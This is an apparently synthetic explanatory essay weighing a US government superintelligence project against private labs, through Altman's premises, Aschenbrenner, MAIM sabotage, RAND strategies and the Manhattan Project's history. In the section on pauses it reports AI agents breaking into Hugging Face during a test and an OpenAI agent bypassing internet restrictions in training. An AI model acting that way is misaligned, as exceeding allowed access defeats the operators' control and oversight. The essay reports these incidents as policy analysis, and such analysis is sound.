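# Whether a US government project could build superintelligence aligned with democratic values faster than private labs

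## Two opposed claims about a government project

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several private companies, known as frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models, are trying to build one. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, a growing number of people have argued that the US government should take over this work, or at least command it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, disagrees, though with some regret.

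Altman gave his reasons in an interview that the news site Axios published on 6 April 2026. Mike Allen, its co-founder, asked him for the case against nationalizing OpenAI and its competitors, which would mean the state taking ownership or command of the companies or their assets. In Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, Altman said that in a different time artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a skilled human across most intellectual work, would have been a government project, like the Apollo program, the Eisenhower highway system and the Manhattan Project. But he didn't think such a project was likely to succeed "in the current way the world works". He said the biggest argument against nationalization was that the United States has to build superintelligence, in line with its democratic values, "before somebody else does", and that this "probably wouldn't work as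 a government project". He called that "a sad thing", and asked instead for a "very, very deep partnership" between the companies and the state.

He had expressed the same regret before. At Harvard Business School in November 2024, he said that "in a well-functioning society this would be a government project", but that since it wasn't happening, a private American project was the better outcome, according to Confino's *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (2024). In early March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, he wrote that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project" but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism quoted this and concluded that Altman expects nationalization, which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote. In the same round of questions, he wrote that he was "terrified" of AI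 companies acting as if they had more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

Altman expresses the same regret in all these remarks, but his reason changes. In 2024 and March 2026, he argued that the government wasn't doing the work and probably wouldn't. In April he made the much stronger claim that it would probably fail if it tried, and he offered no evidence for this in the interview. Later in the same conversation, Allen asked where he would find the functional government that his policy ideas depend on. Altman replied that the country had never had a "super functional" one in his lifetime and had made great strides anyway. If so, dysfunction alone can't rule out a federal project.

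He also has money at stake. Under nationalization he would lose control of his company, while a partnership could bring it contracts and protection. Axios (2026), in the newsletter that carried the interview, remarked that Altman has every reason to hype the technology in order to raise more money at higher valuations. (Axios disclosed that it has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which helps to fund its local editions.) Three months later OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would then have a financial interest in the decision. Altman may still be right, but his claims about what the government can and can't do need to be checked against other evidence.

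### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument for leaving superintelligence to the labs runs like this:

1. The United States must build superintelligence before anyone else does.
2. The system must carry the country's democratic values.
3. A government project would be too slow, or would fail outright.
4. Private labs would do better on both counts, speed and values.

Altman stated the first three but not the fourth. The conclusion depends on the fourth as much as on the others.

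If the first premise is false and little depends on who finishes first, a federal project could take five years longer than the labs and the only harm would be the wait. People who think nobody should be racing might even count the delay as a merit. Altman himself has moved some way in this direction since April, when being first was the main argument. On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that they favor a competitive field over a race with a single winner, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

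Without the second premise, the argument supports whoever is quickest, including a lab with no democratic commitments. The premise is also vaguer than it sounds. Alignment, in the usual technical sense, means making an AI system pursue the aims and keep the limits that its designers intend, so a perfectly aligned system could have terrible values if its designers did. Someone has to choose the values first, and Altman's phrase doesn't specify who. In 2024, according to Confino, he suggested that an AI might talk with billions of people for a couple of hours each about their values and work out what would serve them all. That would be a survey, and it leaves open who would have the authority to act on the results or overrule them.

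If the third premise is false, the government could do what Altman says he would once have wanted it to do, and he has no objection left. The premise also combines two claims, that a government project would be slow and that it would fail, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. Showing that it would be slow requires comparing it with the labs, while showing that it would fail requires finding something in how federal agencies hire, buy and make decisions that would stop them from finishing at any speed.

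Criticism of the government can't establish the fourth premise, because the premise compares the government with the labs. Many federal programs have run late, but that doesn't show that OpenAI would build superintelligence sooner, much less that a system built under its board would answer to the public. If the labs were faster but worse at aligning it with democratic values, neither option would be clearly better. The November essay does little to support the premise. It relies on standards that the labs would agree on among themselves and assigns governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

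### The case for a government project

The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024. In June of that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. In *IV. The Project*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

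Aschenbrenner's first argument is about who would command superintelligence. He expects it to be, at least initially, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and he thinks a chief executive with sole control of it could plausibly overthrow the government. Democracies have already decided that elected governments command the military. The courts, laws and habits that restrain those governments, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have held for a very long time, whereas the AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". On this view, private control would be a more radical step than a government project.

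Aschenbrenner also thinks the risk of espionage is enough by itself to require a government project. Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. He thinks no private company could keep them from a determined foreign intelligence service. Protecting them would take vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure facilities and physical protection of data centers, much of which only the government can provide.

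His argument about safety is more hesitant. He argues that labs competing commercially will find it hard to slow down, even when their own test results are worrying. He imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the alignment results are ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks somebody accountable should make that decision, and that regulation would be too slow. He admits he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at this, but considers it the least bad option.

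Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone prefers. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of spies in the labs. In his scenario, a few hundred core researchers then move to a secure site, and superintelligence follows by 2030. He compares the timing to the Covid pandemic, when Congress went from near-indifference to appropriating trillions of dollars within weeks. His claim leaves more room for agreement with Altman than the tone suggests, because a government project could be inevitable and still likely to fail. Aschenbrenner writes that whether the project will be competent is perhaps the most important open question.

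Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year on that question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concentrates on security. The Harrises toured a data center with former operators, one of whom described an attack that could disable a $2 billion facility for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months. One lab researcher repeated an office joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", since spies probably saw everything it did. The Harrises conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that the United States has no lead until somebody secures the labs. They would put security ahead of research progress,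 because rivals would also benefit from faster progress at an insecure lab.

It is hard to know how much of this to believe, because the interviews are mostly anonymous and the authors redacted large parts of the text, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims. One finding deserves more weight because it goes against the authors' own cause. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they interviewed, including people inside the government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. They said frontier AI moves too fast and requires quick bets on people and money that agencies aren't set up to make. This is roughly Altman's third premise, but it comes from people who have no OpenAI shares to protect.

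The Harrises draw a different conclusion from it than he does. They would leave the engineering to the labs. The government, probably through the Department of Energy, would supervise at a high level and monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. The Harrises doubt that Congress would match the roughly $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, a sum the Harrises put at almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. Private investors would therefore keep paying for capabilities and collect returns on any model that is safe to sell, while taxpayers would fund the parts that investors neglect.

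In between, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a more official call. As Harris and Harris recount, its 2024 annual report recommended that the country establish a "Manhattan Project for AGI". That recommendation concerned AGI rather than superintelligence, which is what Altman and Aschenbrenner are arguing about.

By 2026 the idea had supporters with different motives. After OpenAI and Anthropic filed in June to sell shares to the public, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them. It would run their research as national laboratories and their data centers like water or power utilities. Schneier and Sanders want models "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits"; Altman used nearly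 the same phrase to argue for the opposite conclusion. They have no interest in winning a race to AGI, which they regard as a fanciful goal that the public laboratories should drop. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the danger of AI, as Aschenbrenner does, and describes it as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

### Is such a project inevitable?

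Aschenbrenner reasons that superintelligence will be decisive for national security and that the state will therefore take charge of it. But by the same reasoning, one would have expected a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every modern weapon depends on electric power, as it does on steel, explosives and computers, and the US government mostly buys these from private industry. It keeps secret the last few steps, where ordinary inputs become a bomber or a submarine. The state controls an unusually large part of the supply chain for nuclear weapons.

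The case for state control depends largely on whether a superintelligence is more like a bomb or more like electricity. If the trained model needs a lot of secret data, equipment and expertise around it before it is useful in war, the Pentagon can be one customer among many. If it can break into networks or design weapons on request, anyone with a copy of the weights has most of the weapon, and the case is much stronger. This seems to be Aschenbrenner's better argument, since a model can be stolen by copying a file and an electricity industry can't. But it doesn't show that a government takeover is inevitable. Officials might recognize the danger only when several companies and countries have comparable systems, and a takeover would then secure very little.

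Adam Thierer makes a broader objection in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of goals like safety, security and jobs. Thierer uses this history to argue against government control, but it also bears on Aschenbrenner's forecast of a takeover, which can soon be checked against its dates. If people make these demands every time, the demands are weak evidence that a takeover is coming.

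### What a government project could look like

Here, a government project is one in which federal officials set the goals, control the budget and direct the work, regardless of who employs the researchers. This definition covers quite different arrangements.

The simplest form is a state laboratory, where the researchers become federal employees. Schneier and Sanders propose something close to this, with pay brought into line with the civil service and anyone who objects free to leave. That is a serious drawback if the aim is speed, because rival labs would be hiring. A contractor-operated laboratory avoids some of this problem because a company or university runs it and employs the staff, while the government owns and pays for the facility. Harris and Harris mention a version in which the Department of Energy sponsors a consortium of federally funded research centers.

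Washington could also merge the labs. Aschenbrenner expects them to combine more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A merger would pool chips and researchers and end the commercial race between the labs, but it would also remove the competition that may be making them fast. Later in 2026, Altman described something similar to his staff, according to Inc. Russia, which was relaying a report in The Information. A body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would absorb or oversee the leading labs and supply models to its member countries. He also described two other possible futures. In one, an international agency inspects the labs and tracks their computing power, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. This would be regulation rather than a project, since the agency would build nothing. In the other, a single developer pulls so far ahead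 that it can cut off everyone else's computing power.

Prime contracting leaves the companies intact. The government hires one lead firm to build a system to its specification, and that firm brings in others. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Pentagon's work with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The supplier's incentives depend on the type of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum, so the supplier bears any overrun. A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the government bears the overrun. Nobody can say in advance what a superintelligence will cost, so few firms would sensibly agree to a fixed price, but a cost-plus supplier has less reason to hurry.

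Soft nationalization is the vaguest of these arrangements and the only one that already seems to be under way. The term covers growing state control through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and legal pressure, without full ownership. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would be an example. Another is the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic during a dispute over military contract terms. Fortune's AI editor called this a kind of soft nationalization, according to Cassel in *Sam Altman wonders*. The 1950 act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government orders. A minority stake or a single compulsory order wouldn't amount to a government project. Enough of them together might, though it could be hard to tell when they had.

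These distinctions make the disagreement much smaller. Altman wants a very deep partnership, Aschenbrenner would accept a joint venture, and the Harrises want private engineers under public supervision. All of them could be describing a project with the same facilities and staff, but they would still have to settle who can stop a training run or block the release of a finished model when the company and the government disagree.

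### What "faster" means

The fairest way to compare speed is to start counting for both the government project and the private labs on the day Washington decides to act, with each keeping whatever it has on that day. The form of the project then matters a great deal, because a new state laboratory would start years behind companies that already have the chips, the staff and the previous generation of models, while a merger would inherit all of these.

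The finish line is harder to define. AGI won't work, despite the commission's recommendation, because people disagree about whether it has already arrived. Altman told Axios in April that "we're close enough to AGI that the precise definition matters". Superintelligence is a more distant target and a somewhat clearer one. By Altman's own standard, though, the system must also carry democratic values, and someone must be able to show that it does. The Harrises would add that it must be secure, since finishing first means little if a rival has copied the weights. Each condition adds time for both the government project and the labs.

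Until someone builds superintelligence, analysts have to rely on partial measures. A common one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures a developer's input, which is some guide to who is ahead, but it doesn't measure how capable the model is or whose instructions it will follow.

Even with better measurement, if the government merged the labs in 2027, nobody would ever learn how long they would have taken on their own. Most of the historical precedents have the same problem, because no private team was attempting the job when the state did it.

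## Whether the United States must be first

People who say the United States must win the race expect superintelligence to bring military and economic power that nobody else can match. They think a lead of a few months might be enough to secure that power, and that an authoritarian government would use it to dominate everyone else. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman was still describing a race between democracies and authoritarians in July 2026. In September President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

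### How a short lead could become dominance

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of a few years in superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it used newer weapons and sensors to defeat a large army within weeks. He expects huge numbers of automated researchers to fit decades of military progress into a few years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, once hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently keep the dominance they had after the Soviet Union fell. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* quotes the phrase and calls the vision a mirage.

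Both men assume that a better model soon makes a country stronger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why model capabilities should be decisive while manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, minerals, alliances and logistics are treated as less important. A superintelligence might design a better missile in an afternoon, but a country would still have to build thousands of them, and China has the larger industrial base. His objection is weaker for cyberweapons, which don't need factories.

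People who expect AI to automate its own development care so much about a short lead because accelerating progress could turn it into a large gap in capability. Suppose that, on some agreed measure, both countries' AI doubles in capability every four months and China is eight months behind. China's systems would always be a quarter as capable as America's, and China would reach superintelligence eight months later. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better AI speeds up AI research. The doublings would take four months, then two, then one, and even an endless series of them would take only eight months in total. The leader would finish the whole series just as its rival began it. No real process could go on like this, since chips, electricity and experiments all take time.

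In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it could come within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. He adds that this improvement isn't guaranteed and that new bottlenecks could slow progress.

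The leader also has to keep rivals from copying its advances quickly, because a compounding lead is worth a great deal only if it grows faster than they can catch up. Rivals can steal the leader's model weights, train their own models on its models' answers (distillation), or learn from published research and departing staff. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that analysts disagree about whether rivals will keep imitating breakthroughs quickly or find it slower and more expensive to catch up.

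A government that censors and monitors its citizens would probably use superintelligence to do more of both. But the claim that an American victory is the remedy assumes that the American winner would behave better and could control what it had built. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns both of losing control of AI and of leaving it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Bauschard sees a contradiction, and asks why we should assume the United States will still control AI that is powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were well short of superintelligence in the summer of 2026, but both companies had already disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

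Even if all these claims are true, they don't show that the United States must build superintelligence first, because the country would be equally safe from a Chinese superintelligence if nobody built one. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that neither an agreement nor force could stop China from building one.

### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead over China depends on how it is measured. Axios reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in the summer of 2026 with weights that anyone can download, had reached frontier-level performance. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* also found almost no gap, with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. It used scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. But Arena measures what users like, and two models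 can please people equally well on everyday questions even if only one of them could run a long research project.

Harder tests show a wider gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. Kimi K3 scored 44 in a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited that month, and Xiaomi put its own newest model at 46.3. A lead of about 12 points is clear, but the index doesn't measure how far ahead that is in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to estimate the lead in time by measuring how long Chinese models take to reach a score that an American model reached earlier. At the start of 2026, it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months.

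All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Axios also reported that, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI credited an internal version with advances in ten major open mathematical problems, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger than the gap between their products. A Chinese model that learned from American outputs could also score well even if its makers could not take the lead themselves. Seven months is therefore a reasonable but imprecise working figure.

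The difference in money is much larger. The Stanford index put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This leaves out most Chinese state funding, which goes through government guidance funds. Even so, it's striking that such a large difference in private money has produced a lead of only months. Chinese developers may be more efficient, or, as the Harrises fear, much of what researchers discover with American money may reach them cheaply.

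Western analysts are split on whether the Chinese government is determined to beat the United States at the frontier. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on use, calling for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It doesn't set superintelligence as a target, though a public plan wouldn't reveal a secret program. Some Chinese companies do aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that it was the company's ultimate goal. If the state mostly wants AI in its factories and offices, the race would differ from the one Altman describes. Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before, as the Allies did with the German bomb program.

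### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the most systematic case against the race in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this advantage is what makes racing so dangerous. It gives a rival reason to attack before losing and both sides reason to skimp on safety. Even a winner that kept control of the superintelligence would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy.

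They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma it is usually taken to be. Each country would prefer that both hold back, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both, and each races only because it expects the other to. Good evidence that the other side is holding back can therefore be enough for a country to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is worthless without enforcement, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

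Defenders of the race reply that the evidence is lacking. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and thinks an American slowdown would simply help Beijing. Aschenbrenner argues, more convincingly, that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country can spend six months on a worrying test result if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. This is a good reason to want a lead, but it justifies racing only if the leader eventually stops to use that time, and leaders have a standing reason not to because their lead always looks too small.

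*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) accepts that leaders owe special protection to their own citizens, but argues that they may pursue it only through strategies that don't risk irreversible harm to everyone. On this view, catastrophic risk is a limit on what leaders may do rather than one more downside to weigh against winning, so the possibility that China might win can't by itself justify a program with a serious chance of catastrophe.

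### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a US government crash program to build superintelligence would be vulnerable because a rival state would try to stop it. If the project succeeded, the rival would be at America's mercy. If the Americans lost control of the system, the rival might perish with everyone else.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. The three authors think this threat already exists, since AI projects are easy to damage, and that governments should make it stable. They want states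 to spell out how they would escalate, and to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The argument is easiest to understand with the two countries' positions reversed. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument published in TIME, asks readers to imagine that Beijing has overtaken the American labs and is close to an AI that can improve itself. Few people in Washington would recommend waiting to see what happened next.

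But a training run is harder to recognize than a missile launch, and nuclear deterrence works partly because launches are unmistakable. A state would have to know that its rival was close to superintelligence, find the right data centers, damage them badly enough to matter, and believe that a nuclear-armed opponent wouldn't retaliate. If it doubted that it could strike in time, it might strike too early. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, wisely breaks the theory into separate claims so that readers can judge each one, since any of them could easily fail on its own.

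Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit that often advises the US government, have examined this instability. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the basic version, both countries would do best by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. This result depends on the payoffs Root chose, so it illustrates a danger but doesn't measure its probability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

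The sabotage argument does not clearly favor the labs over a federal project. Hendrycks and colleagues object to any American bid for dominance, and Beijing wouldn't ignore one just because it was privately funded. Still, a national program with superintelligence as its declared goal would remove any remaining doubt about American intentions. Gathering the work at a few sites would also give an attacker fewer targets to find, although a government could defend them better.

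### Keeping several options open

*A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (RAND, 2026) argues that much of this dispute comes from people committing to a strategy before they know what kind of technology they are dealing with. It recommends "Freedom of Action", which means investing now in the ability to change course later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the paper in *Import AI 473* (2026).

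They compare seven strategies. The United States could seek dominance, develop superintelligence jointly with a consortium that includes China, or prepare for coexistence through voluntary commitments and testing. It could seek a verified global moratorium. It could halt its own frontier work and use its full national power to stop or destroy foreign programs. If everything else failed, it could build fortified settlements where some people could survive and keep control over their own lives. Or it could leave development to markets and expect safety to emerge, which Clark thinks is roughly current policy. The best choice depends on five things that are still unknown.

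| Open question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous for its benefits to justify? | Buy time and build defenses | Faster development looks better |
| Can humans and advanced AI live together stably? | Building and deploying it looks better | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states cooperate on restraint? | Agreements become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may be sensible, if the US can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms |
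| Can technology controls suppress AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press on with dangerous work |

The argument that the United States must be first assumes that a decisive lead is possible, that states can't cooperate on restraint, and that the winner can live safely with the superintelligence it builds. Each assumption is defensible, but a government that relied entirely on all three would be in serious trouble if any were wrong.

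Freedom of Action would have the government learn to monitor computing power and frontier systems at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, train regulators and write emergency plans, rather than take charge of building superintelligence. This work would also help prepare for a federal project. The weakness is that the government could lose options while it waits for clearer evidence. If advances in AI really do speed up further AI research, someone else may decide the outcome first.

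Two other RAND researchers, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, focus on the risk of disaster during the transition. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), sets out a strategy for getting the United States through the transition without a war, whatever the pace of the technology, rather than for winning the race or slowing it. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), they said that the belief in a winner-takes-all race is itself dangerous, because governments acting on expectations and fears about AI can easily misread each other. So Altman's first premise could do harm even if it's false, if enough officials believe it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to an event with several disciplines, where being competitive includes resilience and risk management.

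### The leaders ask to slow down

In 2026, some of the people leading the race to superintelligence began asking for a way to slow it. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. He doubts that the government could build superintelligence, but according to Axios he wanted it, rather than any single company, to control those tools and decide when to use them.

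Labs then began pausing training themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses were responses to failures, and most lasted weeks, but they show that a leading company can stop for a while without losing its place.

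Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a deliberate slowdown. He had concluded that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where there were legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek worldwide coordination. He didn't propose to halt training, and he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent that, he wanted tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft and distillation.

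Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he also accepts that the democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. If that lead is about seven months, they can't delay by a year without falling behind. They would first have to widen the lead, by keeping chips from China and stopping it from stealing models, or persuade China to slow down as well.

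Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower one. A slower race favors whichever company is ahead. Altman nonetheless endorsed the plan and said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

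The two governments were less receptive. Trump refused to slow down. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's Al development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reading is understandable given Amodei's conditions about chips.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing down. The main precedent was a November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict,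 Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes that agreement as modest but a possible foundation for further restraint.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two countries that could agree to restrain their race to AGI. Each first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Until AGI arrives, the two then choose repeatedly whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but stopping a country that simply wants to reach AGI first requires detection. Detection deters less as AGI seems to get closer, because little time remains to punish a cheat. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, hopes for a much larger bargain. In its *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up, while each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing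 power.

If restraint is possible, speed is a poor measure of a government project. In the RAND model, the government needs to see what its own labs are doing so that it can prove to a rival that they have stopped. A federal project, or even close federal supervision, might be worth having for that reason alone, even if it were slower than the labs. If restraint fails, speed matters mainly for keeping enough of a lead to stop when a system misbehaves. Finishing three months sooner would gain very little if the project had no time to spare for stopping.

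## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is an obvious precedent for a government project to build advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Rebecca Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). The original project is also strong evidence that a big federal technology project can succeed, because officials took a weapon that existed only on paper and had it working in about three years. How relevant this is to AI depends on why the project was fast and how many of those reasons would still apply.

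### Two slow years and three fast ones

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms, so a large enough lump of the right material would explode in a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb using this reaction might be possible.

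The government responded slowly. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but Aschenbrenner recounts in *Situational Awareness* that Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, waited months for $6,000 for his research. In 1941 the British concluded that a bomb could be built, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor. Szilard thought the government's slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

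Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, and that summer the Army Corps of Engineers took over. In September the Army chose Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, to lead the project. Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December, and Roosevelt gave final approval before the end of the month. The Army tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. On 6 and 9 August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

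The test came two years and seven months after Roosevelt's final approval and almost six years after Einstein's letter. The shorter figure is the fairer measure of how fast a government can work once it has decided to act. But a rival can keep working while the government decides, and in this case the government went more than two years without deciding.

An article in The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb resulted from decades of open science, funded by the government and shared among close allies, rather than from three years of secret work. Its point about openness is good, since Fermi, Szilard and many of their colleagues were refugees who had learned their physics in Europe. Its point about government funding is weaker, because universities and private foundations paid for much of American physics before the war. Either way, the project relied on public knowledge that scientists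 could not have built up under its secrecy rules.

### What it cost

An early estimate put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times that estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its peak year it took about 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Epoch AI estimates that the same share of GDP today would be about $122 billion. That is less than half of what the Harrises say the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

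The Manhattan Project was affordable for a country at war. The B-29 bomber program cost about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, out of a total American war cost of about $3.3 trillion, which works out at 0.6%.

The project's workforce peaked in June 1944 at around 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans. Most of them didn't know what they were making. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that about 80% of the money went to two industrial sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, received only 4%. So the project was mostly construction and manufacturing, which a government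 at war can speed up by decree far more easily than it can speed up research.

### Why it was fast

A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by exploiting a weight difference of about 1%. The other candidate was plutonium, which they had to make in a reactor. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, so Groves pursued several at once.

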